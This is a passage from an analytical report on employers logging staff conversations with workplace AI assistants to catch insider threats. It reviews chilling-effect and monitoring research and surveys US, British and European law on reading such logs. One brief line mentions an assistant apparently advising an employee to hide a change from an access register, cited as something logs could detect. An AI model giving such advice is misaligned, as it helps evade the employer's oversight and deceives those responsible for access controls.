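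In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first released in 2014, Marthews and Tucker found a smaller effect on Google searches. They asked people to rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get the searcher into trouble, then compared search volumes in 11 countries before and after the revelations. In the United States, searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government fell by around 5 per cent. In other countries, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell.

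Wikipedia has so many readers that almost everyone who stopped reading about car bombs there must have been harmless. An employer that announces it is searching AI conversations should likewise expect harmless employees to avoid some topics. An employee such as Dana might avoid asking the company's assistant what counts as a reportable foreign contact, in case the question looks suspicious, and then fail to report one.

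Neither study could follow individuals, so some of those people may have found the same information somewhere else. Similarly, if worrying conversations disappeared from an employer's logs, the logs wouldn't show whether staff had stopped having them or had moved them to their phones.

### How staff behave under monitoring

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2023) combined 94 samples covering 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance (r = −0.01). Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (r = 0.11), but that correlation accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in stress between people, so most staff could presumably tolerate it. Workers viewed monitoring more favourably when it was transparent and less invasive, and reading people's conversations is towards the invasive end.

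For security, misconduct matters more than performance. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples and found slightly more counterproductive behaviour among monitored staff, with a weak correlation of about 0.09. Misconduct could also be the cause of the monitoring, since employers may monitor people more closely where they already have trouble.

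In *Stripped of Agency*, published in the *Journal of Management*, Thiel and colleagues tried to find out whether monitoring leads employees to break rules or rule-breaking leads employers to monitor. They first surveyed just over 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, stealing office equipment and damaging property. The researchers then gave 200 other employees a set of tasks with a chance to cheat. The half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more than the other half.

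Thiel and colleagues think that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct because they see policing it as someone else's job. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly. The experiment measured cheating on a short task, which is very different from espionage, but few experiments could test anything closer. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that monitoring can only make staff more honest.

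Staff may also respond differently to monitoring by an algorithm than by a person. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments with about 1,200 people in total. Participants felt they had less autonomy when they thought an algorithm, rather than a human, was monitoring them, and in two of the experiments they said they were more likely to resist. The difference shrank when they were told the monitoring was meant to help them improve rather than to judge them. An insider-threat program would have trouble giving that explanation honestly.

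### Evidence that monitoring deters

Monitoring can also work. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. The restaurants started at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had the software with those that did not yet have it. Detectable theft fell by about a fifth and revenue rose by around 7 per cent, mostly because existing staff changed their behaviour, not because the restaurants replaced them.

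That is stronger evidence than a cheating task because it comes from real theft in real workplaces. It also shows when deterrence is likely to succeed. The software looked for a narrow kind of act that everyone knew was wrong, and waiters had to put every sale through the restaurant's system, so they could not switch to an unmonitored one.

Pasting restricted files into a chatbot is the AI use that comes closest. The rule can be clear, the software can look for a specific act, and the files start on the employer's computers. Many people who do it are careless or in a hurry, as Dana was, and a reminder that the company records such pastes might be enough to stop them. The reminder would work better if the company also gave her an approved assistant that could make the table before five o'clock.

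Recording is much less suited to grievance and distress. Being angry with a manager isn't an offence, so the employer can't deter it, and recording mostly gives Dana a reason to write about it on her phone instead.

### Displacement and lost requests for help

There is little direct evidence on how many employees move their AI conversations elsewhere when they learn that their employer reads them. PagerDuty found that some employees used personal devices to hide AI use, but they were avoiding rules about which tools they could use and may not have thought about logging.

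Under the earlier assumptions, even a moderate drop in the share of telling conversations on recorded channels, from 30 per cent to 20, would cut the share leading to action from 10.8 per cent to 7.2. Perfect flagging wouldn't make up the loss. With flagging unchanged, analysts would have to act on 75 per cent of flags, instead of 50, to restore the original share.

The people who move probably won't be typical either. Someone planning a theft has a stronger reason than someone who is merely careless to think about who might read the conversation. Displacement would then remove the conversations most useful for detecting insider threats and leave those of people with nothing to hide. Some malicious insiders are also careless, so logging would still catch a few.

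An employer that keeps its logging secret might avoid some displacement, but the logging wouldn't deter staff who didn't know about it. The employer would also risk making staff much angrier when they found out, and it may have a legal duty to tell them.

Requests for help that employees never make are harder to count. Hoge and colleagues (2004, *New England Journal of Medicine*) surveyed American soldiers and Marines about barriers to mental-health care. Among those who met the criteria for a mental disorder, half said that seeking care would harm their career, and about two-thirds thought others would see them as weak. They were worried about commanders and comrades, but an employee with a security clearance could easily have the same fear about a log of her AI conversations.

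An assistant that suggests a repayment plan or a counsellor may help the employer too, because money trouble is one of the stressors in the critical-path model. If logging leads Dana to ask on her phone instead, her employer loses the record, but she may still get good advice. The worst outcome for everyone is that she tells nobody, because she then gets no advice and her employer loses the benefit of that advice as well as the record.

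### Positive deterrence

Researchers at CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, have argued that insider threat programs rely too heavily on watching and punishing people. They recommend adding "positive deterrence", which means giving employees reasons to act in the organisation's interest. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore et al., 2016) focuses on how engaged people are in their jobs, how well they get on with co-workers, and whether they feel the organisation supports them.

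In a survey of members of a group of insider-threat programs, organisations whose staff seemed to feel better supported had fewer deliberate incidents. Support appeared to matter more than the other two factors surveyed. The evidence is thin, because only about two dozen organisations answered, and program staff were judging how their colleagues felt. Organisations with fewer incidents may also just be more pleasant places to work. But the finding fits the critical-path model, in which a fair response from the employer can stop someone from going on to do harm, and Thiel's result that fair treatment weakened the link between monitoring and cheating.

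Moore and colleagues want these measures to complement monitoring, not replace it. An employer might settle pay disputes quickly, train managers to handle complaints, and make it easy to get help with debt without going through the security office. All of these can help Dana even if she types somewhere her employer doesn't log. But they would cost money, and the employer would find it hard to prove afterwards that they had prevented a leak.

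Logging could undermine this work if staff took it as a sign of distrust. A system that only flagged restricted files leaving the company would probably do less damage than one that scored everyone's messages for unhappiness, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

Positive deterrence also has gaps. It would do little to stop someone who took the job to spy. It probably wouldn't have protected Owen either, since he had no grievance for his employer to resolve.

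## What United States law allows

United States law seldom stops employers from reading what staff type on company systems, as long as the staff had clear notice. Notice weakens any claim that a conversation was private, and an employee who keeps typing after receiving it has usually consented. An employer that secretly logs conversations with its AI assistant therefore gives up much of its legal protection. Stricter rules apply to accounts the employer doesn't own and to subjects that Congress or a state protects, such as whistleblowing.

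### Federal agencies and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment bars the government from making unreasonable searches, including searches of its own employees. In the main workplace case, *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), officials at a California state hospital had searched the office of Magno Ortega, a psychiatrist under investigation, and taken personal items from his desk and filing cabinets. The Supreme Court held that public employees can reasonably expect some privacy at work, but that a supervisor looking into misconduct doesn't need a warrant.

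Four justices set a two-part test for such searches. Before searching, the supervisor must have reasonable grounds to expect evidence of misconduct, and the search must be no more intrusive than the suspected misconduct justifies. Justice Antonin Scalia, who supplied the fifth vote, would have allowed any workplace search that would be normal in a private company.

The four justices left open whether an employer must suspect a particular person before searching. Opening one employee's log after she pastes a restricted file into a chat should easily pass their test. Searching everyone's conversations for signs of grievance is less certain to pass, because the agency doesn't suspect anyone in particular.

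In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Court considered messages on a pager that a California city had given Jeff Quon, a police sergeant, for work. The city had told staff in a written policy not to expect privacy, but a lieutenant told Quon that nobody would read his messages if he paid for any above the monthly limit. The police chief later obtained two months of the messages to find out whether the limit was too low, and many were personal.

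The justices assumed that Quon could expect privacy but upheld the search because it had a legitimate purpose, covered only two months and left out messages he sent off duty. They declined to set a broader rule for new technology. Because they only assumed that he could expect privacy, the case did not settle whether the lieutenant's promise overrode the written policy. An agency whose help desk tells staff that "nobody reads the chats" would give employees the same argument.

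Lower courts have paid close attention to what the employer told its staff. In *United States v. Simons* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that an engineer at a CIA division couldn't expect privacy in his internet use, because the division had announced that it would audit and inspect it. In *Leventhal v. Knapek* (2001), another appeals court found that a New York state accountant could expect privacy in his office computer, because his department didn't routinely search computers and hadn't warned him that it might. The court still upheld the search as reasonable.

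The wording of a login banner can matter too. In *United States v. Long* (2006), the highest military court ruled that a Marine could expect privacy in her emails on a government computer even though she had clicked past a banner. The banner mainly described monitoring to protect and manage the system, but investigators were looking for evidence of drug use. The Pentagon's current banner lists misconduct, law-enforcement and counterintelligence investigations among its purposes, which makes it much harder to claim the same expectation of privacy.

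In 2009 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that employees have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their communications on an agency's network if the agency consistently uses a suitable banner or user agreement. On that view, screening everyone's conversations isn't a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, so the Amendment doesn't require the agency to suspect a particular person first. No court appears to have ruled on whether this reasoning applies to months of personal conversations with an AI.

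### What the Privacy Act adds

An insider-threat hub that may lawfully read a conversation must still follow rules about keeping it. The Privacy Act of 1974 applies to federal "systems of records", which are collections that an agency searches by a person's name or another identifier. GSA says it doesn't regularly search its USAi gateway that way. An insider-threat hub does search by identifier, because it assesses particular people.

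The agency must publish a system-of-records notice in the Federal Register. The notice lists whose records the system holds, what kinds they are, where they come from and who may receive them. The Pentagon published one for DITMAC and its hubs in 2016. An agency that plans to add AI conversations must check whether its existing notice covers them, and revise the notice if it doesn't.

The act also restricts records that describe how someone exercises First Amendment rights, such as speech, worship and political association. An agency may keep such a record only if a statute or the person it describes expressly authorises it, or if it is pertinent to an authorised law-enforcement activity. Agencies can exempt investigative files from several other parts of the act, but not from this restriction. In *Albright v. United States* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the restriction could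 cover a videotape of employees complaining about their job classifications, even if the agency never filed the tape under anyone's name.

AI conversations will contain a lot of this material. An employee might ask the agency's assistant to improve a letter to her senator, or tell it that she despises the president's foreign policy. Nathan Laatsch was allegedly disgruntled with the administration, so an analyst might want to keep the second remark. The analyst's legal case for keeping it would be strong if it bore on an open espionage inquiry, but much weaker if it were kept only in case it mattered later. A general login banner probably isn't the express authorisation that the act requires.

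Courts disagree about whether the justification must last as long as the agency keeps the record. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), the appeals court for the western states ruled that the FBI needed a current law-enforcement reason to keep a memo about the website Antiwar.com. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., has instead considered whether the agency had a reason when it made the record. A hub that keeps years of everyone's conversations to catch a slow approach by a compromised assistant would have trouble justifying that under *Garris*.

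### Private employers and the federal communications laws

The Fourth Amendment doesn't normally bind a private company, but it may bind one that does government work. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to private railways that tested workers for drugs under federal regulations. A contractor that the government requires to run user activity monitoring on classified systems could face a similar argument.

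Two statutes are the main constraints on most companies, and they also bind agencies. One, the Wiretap Act, bans intercepting the contents of a communication, and courts generally take "intercept" to mean copying a message as it travels. A proxy or gateway that records each prompt on its way to the model probably intercepts it, but a compliance export probably doesn't, because it retrieves conversations the provider has already stored.

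Consent is the act's most useful exception for employers. Federal law requires only one party's consent, which an employee normally gives by signing a clear monitoring policy. Some states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. It isn't settled how that rule applies when one side is software. An employer can reduce the uncertainty by getting the employee's written consent and making sure its contract with the AI provider permits recording.

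The law also makes an exception for telephone equipment that a business uses in the ordinary course of its work. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co.* (1983), a company monitored sales calls with its staff's knowledge, and a supervisor listened while an employee, Carmen Watkins, told a friend about a job interview. The appeals court held that the exception let the supervisor listen only long enough to learn that the call was personal.

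It is unclear how well a rule for telephones fits an AI assistant, so consent is the safer basis. But *Watkins* also shows that consent has limits, since Watkins had agreed to monitoring of sales calls but not private ones. If Dana's company tells staff it records prompts "to improve the service", she hasn't clearly agreed to have her prompts searched for signs of disloyalty.

The Stored Communications Act covers messages after they arrive. It penalises unauthorised access to a communications service, but exempts access that the provider has authorised. In *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co.* (2003), the insurer suspected that one of its agents, Richard Fraser, was passing secrets to competitors, and searched his email on its own server. An appeals court found no violation because Nationwide ran the system that stored the messages.

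An employer with Claude Enterprise or ChatGPT Enterprise doesn't run the server, so it needs the provider to be legally free to hand over the text. In 2008, in an earlier round of the *Quon* litigation, an appeals court ruled that the pager company had broken the act by giving Quon's messages to the city, which paid for the service but hadn't sent or received them. The act is less strict with companies that store or process data for a customer, which may release it with that customer's consent. An enterprise AI provider looks more like this second kind of company, and an employee's written consent should be enough in either case.

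### State laws on notice

According to Fisher Phillips' *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance*, New York employers that monitor staff communications or internet use must give new employees written notice, get their acknowledgement and post a notice where people will see it. Mentioning monitoring in a handbook is not enough. The state attorney general can impose a penalty of up to $500 for a first offence, and more for later ones. Connecticut and Delaware also have notice laws, though Connecticut lets an employer skip the notice when it has reasonable grounds to suspect certain misconduct and monitoring may produce evidence of it.

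Maine went further in 2026 with a law that covers public and private employers of every size and appears to include contract workers, according to Littler's *Maine Joins Three Northeastern States Regulating Workplace Electronic Monitoring*. Fisher Phillips expected it to take effect on 14 July. Employers must tell staff before using surveillance and repeat the notice in writing every year. Manatt's *State Law Updates in California, Maine and New York* adds that employees can refuse to install monitoring software on their own devices. The law also bans surveillance in an employee's home unless the job requires it, which could cause disputes about company laptops used at home.

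Business groups objected that notifying employees of monitoring could alert people under investigation, according to Brightmine's *Maine Passes Employer Surveillance Law*. The objection has some merit when an employer wants to start a new kind of monitoring because of one suspect, but little when logging is routine, because a notice sent to everyone each January gives a thief no reason to think the company suspects her.

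### California's new limits

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on AI at work. Unions had backed nine AI bills that year and won seven (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center said there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring (quoted in Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). Her statement overlooks the notice laws, but most states had done little to limit what an employer may look for.

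AB 1883, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is the most important of the new laws for insider-threat programs. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), an employer may not use an AI surveillance tool to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state. The definition of a surveillance tool covers almost any system that collects employees' communications, so a program that exported AI conversations and had a model score them for anger or distress would very likely break the law. The penalty is up to $500 per violation. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) warns that the total could grow quickly if officials count violations per employee or per use.

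Some uses of AI on the logs don't involve emotion, such as a rule that detects restricted test results in a prompt, or one that flags an assistant for telling Owen to hide a change from the access register. A search for "disgruntlement" is much riskier, though a company could argue that it was looking for statements of intent, not feelings.

Employers may also try to rely on a sentence in AB 1883 that preserves surveillance tools used "to ensure safety, or otherwise" if they fall outside the ban. A company could read this as permission to look for rage that might precede violence. Barnes & Thornburg takes the narrower view that a tool must avoid the prohibited uses whatever its purpose.

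Defence contractors have an exemption, but only for operations under a federal statute, regulation or contract, and only where the surveillance tool is reasonably necessary to comply. The federal insider-threat rules don't clearly require Dana's employer to have an AI judge the mood of staff who use an ordinary office assistant, so the company would be unwise to assume the exemption covers that.

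A second law, SB 947, applies from 1 July 2027 and limits what an employer may do after software flags a conversation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone solely on the basis of an automated decision system. The term includes software that produces a score or classification to help people decide, so it probably covers a model that flags conversations. If the employer relies mainly on the software's result, a person must corroborate it with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. The employer may not use a result that the person can't corroborate.

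The employee must then receive a written notice that the employer relied mainly on software, and can ask for a description of the data about her that it used. The law also bars employers from using these systems to infer protected characteristics, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against those workers. The law has a defence exemption like AB 1883's. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2025 as overbroad and partly redundant, according to Fisher Phillips' *Employer Guide to California’s New Workplace Laws Coming in 2026*.

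Two other California bills have broad titles but little effect on the logging of AI conversations. The final text of AB 1331, "Workplace surveillance", restricts surveillance only in workplace bathrooms (GovBuddy, *AB 1331*, 2026). SB 238 stalled in committee after its author cancelled a July 2026 hearing (LegiScan, *CA SB238*). None of these state laws binds a federal agency, because states generally can't regulate the federal government's operations.

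### Reaching a personal account

Owning a laptop doesn't entitle an employer to access the accounts that people open on it. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a gym owner found a former employee's email password saved on a company computer and used it to read his personal messages. A federal court ruled that she had violated the Stored Communications Act. The company's policy covered its own equipment, and the messages were on someone else's server.

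The same reasoning should apply if Dana leaves her own ChatGPT account open at work. Her employer may be able to record her screen while she types, if its policy clearly says so, but it shouldn't scroll back through last month's conversations. Many states also bar employers from demanding passwords to personal accounts. California's version defines social media to include online accounts in general, but it lets an employer request content it reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct investigation.

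If the Stored Communications Act covers AI chats, a provider that serves the public cannot legally give an employer the text of those chats without consent from someone entitled to give it. The act has no exception for a subpoena in a civil lawsuit, so an employer that sues Dana would have to ask her for the conversations and, if she refused, ask the court to order her to produce them.

Criminal investigators have more options. They can get basic account details, such as a name and payment record, with a subpoena. For certain other records, they need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation. For the conversations themselves, they will probably need a warrant, which a judge can issue only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The act's wording would allow investigators to get some stored text without a warrant, but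 in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) an appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment requires one for email.

It is less certain that AI chats deserve the same protection as email. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) quotes another New York judge's view that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily give an AI company. That view came from a civil copyright case against OpenAI, so it doesn't settle what the police need to obtain chats, though a prosecutor could still cite it.

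Investigators may be able to obtain an employee's AI conversations without going to the provider. Bradley Heppner, a company executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to work on his defence. The FBI found about 31 documents recording these conversations among the material it seized from his home under a search warrant. An insider-threat hub can't obtain such a warrant itself and has to refer the case to the FBI or another agency that can.

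In spy cases the FBI can also apply to the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court if it has probable cause to believe that someone is an agent of a foreign power. It can use national security letters, which don't need a judge's approval, to obtain subscriber details but not the text of conversations. In an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, a provider may volunteer information to the government.

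### What clearance holders agree to

People with security clearances give up more privacy than other employees. They sign a release that lets investigators collect information from employers, schools, landlords and others. They also consent to checks of their finances, credit and travel, and have to report certain foreign contacts. But the monitoring agreement they sign covers agency networks, not a chatbot on their own phone.

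A 2016 directive from the Director of National Intelligence lets background investigators look at public social media but bars them from asking for passwords or making someone log in to a private account. The directive doesn't mention AI chats. It would be odd if investigators could demand a person's messages to a chatbot but not their private messages to a friend, though nobody seems to have settled the question.

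Investigators can ask about AI use, and one clearance lawyer says some already do. A clearance holder who refuses to answer a relevant question may lose the clearance, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance. The risk of losing it gives the government considerable leverage even without access to the holder's AI account.

### Whistleblowing

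Mondaq's *Chatbots, Counsel and Caution* points out that employees use AI to dispute discipline, request disability accommodations and engage in legally protected activity. An employer that collects these conversations lawfully can still break the law by how it uses them. This is most likely with whistleblowing, because a rule meant to detect leaks can easily flag it.

The standard cautionary example is the Food and Drug Administration, which in 2010 began using monitoring software to capture the screens and keystrokes of scientists who had complained that it was approving unsafe medical devices. The agency said it was looking for leaks of confidential business information. The software collected tens of thousands of pages, including messages to members of Congress, lawyers and the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), the agency that protects federal whistleblowers.

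In June 2012 the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) sent federal agencies guidance on monitoring, which it updated in 2018. Under that guidance, deliberately targeting an employee's communications with OSC or an inspector general, including draft complaints, could support a finding of retaliation. An employee who asks the agency's AI assistant to tidy up a complaint has created such a draft. An insider-threat hub can come across it by accident without breaking the law, but writing a rule that searches for phrases such as "inspector general" would be reckless.

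The Whistleblower Protection Act protects most federal employees who disclose illegality, gross waste or a danger to public safety. The disclosure can be made to almost anyone, unless the information is classified or another law makes it secret. Classified information must go to an approved recipient, such as an inspector general.

The act doesn't cover the intelligence agencies, whose staff rely on a 2012 presidential directive and later statutes. These bar retaliation, including through a person's security clearance, but only for disclosures to listed recipients such as inspectors general, agency heads and the congressional intelligence committees. AI assistants aren't listed, so an intelligence officer who types an allegation into one has no clear protection until she takes it to a listed recipient. Pasting classified evidence into an unapproved chatbot would be a separate offence.

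Private-sector whistleblowers depend on several narrower laws. One gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Owen gave an unknown outside account access, so the immunity probably wouldn't cover him, although his log would be the best evidence that he acted in good faith.

### Union activity and health

The National Labor Relations Act protects private-sector employees who organise or act together over pay and conditions. An employer that spies on such activity, or gives staff the impression that it does, can break the law even if it punishes no one. One person complaining to a chatbot isn't group action, but the Act also protects an employee who is preparing to start group action. If Dana asks the company's assistant to draft a message urging her colleagues to demand overtime pay, and the security team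 flags the draft and passes it to her manager, the company risks breaking the law.

In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board proposed a stricter test that would presume intrusive monitoring unlawful if it tended to discourage protected activity. The acting general counsel withdrew the proposal in February 2025, which left the older rules in place. A separate labour law covers federal employees, but the president can exclude agencies that do national-security work.

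The Americans with Disabilities Act lets an employer ask employees questions that are likely to reveal a disability only if the questions are job-related and consistent with business necessity. A parallel law applies to federal agencies. If an analyst is checking test results that an employee pasted into an AI chat and reads that she takes antidepressants, the analyst hasn't asked her anything. An employer that writes a detection rule to find signs of depression comes closer to asking, though no court appears to have decided whether that counts.

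The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act treats a relative's medical history as genetic information about the employee, so it covers Dana's remark that her mother had breast cancer. The law makes an exception for accidental discovery, but not for a search likely to turn up such information. HIPAA, the better-known health-privacy law, gives employees little protection here because it covers health plans and medical providers, not employers acting as employers.

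### Legal advice

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. In the *Heppner* case, Judge Rakoff ruled that neither one protected the defendant's conversations with Claude.

After learning that he was the target of an investigation, Heppner had used a consumer version of Claude on his own initiative and later shared the results with his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that the conversations weren't confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties. He thought it was less clear whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, but concluded that he wasn't seeking it from Claude. The documents weren't work product either, because Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked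 for them and they didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude.

Other courts have been more protective. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) compares *Heppner* with two employment cases in which the workers represented themselves. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan magistrate judge refused to make the worker hand over her AI materials, reasoning that chatbots are "tools, not persons". In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado court also protected a worker's preparations but made him name the AI tool he used. The court barred both sides from putting confidential information into any AI whose provider could train on it or pass it on.

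A Texas business court ruled the same way in June 2026. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the judge disagreed with *Heppner* and found that a company principal's AI conversations could count as work product under Texas rules. He still ordered the company to hand over any evidence from the lawsuit that it had shared with the AI.

It is unclear how these rulings apply to enterprise accounts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that *Heppner* left open whether a non-public tool would change the analysis, while Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the ruling's reasoning also applies to some enterprise services. Mintz advises companies to use enterprise tools for sensitive legal matters because the contracts for those tools promise more confidentiality.

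That advice protects the company, but it could hurt an employee who is preparing a claim against it. Under the reasoning of the Michigan and Texas decisions, someone loses work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one. If Dana uses the company's assistant to plan a discrimination claim against the company, her opponent runs the account and can export the conversation, so the reasoning that protected the Michigan worker might not protect her.

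Older email cases divide along similar lines. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), New Jersey's highest court protected an employee's messages to her lawyer because she sent them from a personal webmail account, even though she used a company laptop. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Co.* (2011), a California appeals court refused to protect messages that an employee sent her lawyer through the company's email after the company had warned staff that it might inspect their messages. An analyst who opens a conversation with or about an employee's lawyer would be wise to stop reading and ask the company's lawyers how to proceed.

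### Whether an employer has disciplined anyone over an AI chat

Little case law covers the employer's side of this, perhaps because the situation is so new. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, writes that nobody has shown an employer reading what an employee typed into an enterprise AI tool and disciplining them for it. No such case seems to have become public, but it could easily have happened in private, since most disciplinary decisions never reach a court and a dismissed employee may not learn what prompted the investigation.

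The nearest cases differ in important ways. *Employee Breaches Confidentiality by Using GenAI* (Prisk, 2026) describes a New Zealand worker who put the employer's confidential information into a generative AI platform while preparing for a disciplinary investigation. The country's employment disputes authority found that the worker had breached a duty of confidentiality by sharing the information, regardless of what else the worker had said to the AI.

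Illingworth's closest example concerns messages between people. After one report of misuse, the British telecoms company BT reviewed three months of Teams messages at a contact centre and dismissed two employees. Both won unfair dismissal claims and received awards of £26,396 and £31,553. The judge found that the managers had completely closed minds.

American employees might have less protection, because most private employers can dismiss people without a good reason. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury Co.* (1996), a company fired a manager over angry emails to his supervisor, although it had allegedly promised staff that it wouldn't use their emails against them. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed his claim. Government employees and people with union contracts usually have better protection, because their employer has to justify the dismissal.

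Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026) reports that a Delaware court used a chief executive's ChatGPT sessions to help establish that his stated reasons for firing a subsidiary's executives were a pretext. A program that archives employees' AI conversations also keeps managers' conversations, and a dismissed employee's lawyer may ask for them.

### Authority and limits by situation

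| Situation | Main authority to read the conversation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency's own assistant | Login banner and user agreement; *O'Connor* and *Quon* for work-related searches | Privacy Act, especially on First Amendment activity; whistleblower protections |
| Private employer's enterprise account | Employee's consent; provider's authorisation under the Stored Communications Act | State notice laws; California's ban on AI that infers emotion; labour and disability law |
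| Defence contractor's enterprise account | The same, plus federal insider-threat rules | California's exemptions cover only what federal rules or contracts reasonably require |
| Personal account on a work computer | Consent to device monitoring, for what the employee types or displays | No right to open the account or read its stored history |
| Personal account on the employee's own device | None for the employer; normally a warrant for criminal investigators | Probable cause; state laws on personal passwords |
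| Clearance holder's personal account | Answers to security questions; a warrant or foreign-intelligence order for the text | No general consent to searches of private accounts |

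## What European and British law allows

An American employer that gives clear notice has met most of the legal requirements for reading its staff's AI conversations. In Europe and Britain, the employer must also show why it needs the conversations, why less information wouldn't be enough, and why its need outweighs the employee's privacy.

The main law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Both cover almost anything an employer does with information about an identifiable person, including storing it, so they apply to an archive of conversations even if nobody opens it. Fines under the EU GDPR can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

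### Why consent is a weak basis

An employer needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Consent is one, but it is valid only if the person gives it freely and can withdraw it without suffering for it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, explains in *Data protection and monitoring workers* that consent is not usually appropriate at work, because employees are likely to feel they have no choice.

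Suppose Dana's radar company opens offices in Munich and Bristol and asks staff there to sign the American monitoring form. A new engineer on probation will sign whatever the personnel office gives him, so his signature is little evidence that he consented freely. If the company relied on consent, it would also have to stop logging anyone who withdrew it, and an engineer planning to steal designs would have the most reason to do so.

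The other legal grounds are narrower than they look. An employer can't make monitoring necessary for the employment contract just by adding a clause about it. It can rely on a legal obligation only if a specific law requires the monitoring. Public bodies can often rely on their official tasks, but most companies will have to rely on "legitimate interests". The ICO breaks this ground into three tests: the employer must have a legitimate purpose, the monitoring must be necessary for that purpose, and the employee's interests, rights and freedoms must not override it.

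Several other articles of the GDPR apply whichever ground the employer chooses.

| GDPR article | Rule | Effect on a log of AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Collect data for a stated purpose, and no more or longer than it requires | No keeping years of conversations in case they prove useful |
| 9 | Extra conditions for special-category data, such as health, politics, religion and union membership | Legitimate interests alone are not enough |
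| 13 | Tell people what data the employer collects, why, and for how long | Secret logging needs an exceptional justification |
| 15 | Give people a copy of their data on request, with some exceptions | An employee may be able to see her risk score |
| 21 | Let people object to processing based on legitimate interests | The employer must answer with compelling reasons |
| 22 | Restrict serious decisions made solely by software | No dismissal on a score alone |
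| 35 | Assess the risks before starting high-risk processing | The assessment comes before the first log |

Article 9 may be the hardest provision to satisfy. Employees tell assistants about antidepressants, union meetings and their sexuality, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the article can cover data that reveals this kind of information only indirectly. Dana's remark that she feels at home in her parents' country could therefore count as data about her ethnic origin. Explicit consent would satisfy the article, but it has the same weakness as ordinary consent. The other conditions cover specific needs, such as duties under employment law, legal claims, or a substantial public interest that legislation recognises.

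An employer needs a special-category condition if its monitoring could pick up special-category data, even if it isn't looking for that data. The ICO gives the example of a bank that monitors all its email to prevent fraud and could pick up messages to union representatives or occupational-health staff.

### Bărbulescu v. Romania

The leading European case on reading employees' messages concerned a Yahoo Messenger account. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer at a private Romanian company, had set up the account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week and accused him of using it for personal messages. When he denied this, the company produced 45 pages of transcripts, including intimate messages to his fiancée. It dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use of company computers.

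The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, and in 2016 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. The European Court of Human Rights' *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017) reports that the court's Grand Chamber then ruled, by eleven votes to six, that Romania had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. The Grand Chamber held that an employer's rules can't reduce an employee's private social life at work to nothing.

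The judges faulted the Romanian courts for not properly weighing the two sides' interests. They had failed, for instance, to establish whether the company had warned Bărbulescu beforehand that it might monitor his messages, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). The judgment also set out factors for national courts to consider in later cases, which the law firm Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017) describes. They amount to six questions:

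1. Did the employer clearly tell the employee in advance that it might monitor messages, and how?
2. How far did the monitoring go? Recording that messages passed is less intrusive than reading them, and it also matters how long the monitoring lasted and how many people saw the results.
3. Did the employer have a legitimate reason? Reading content requires a weightier one.
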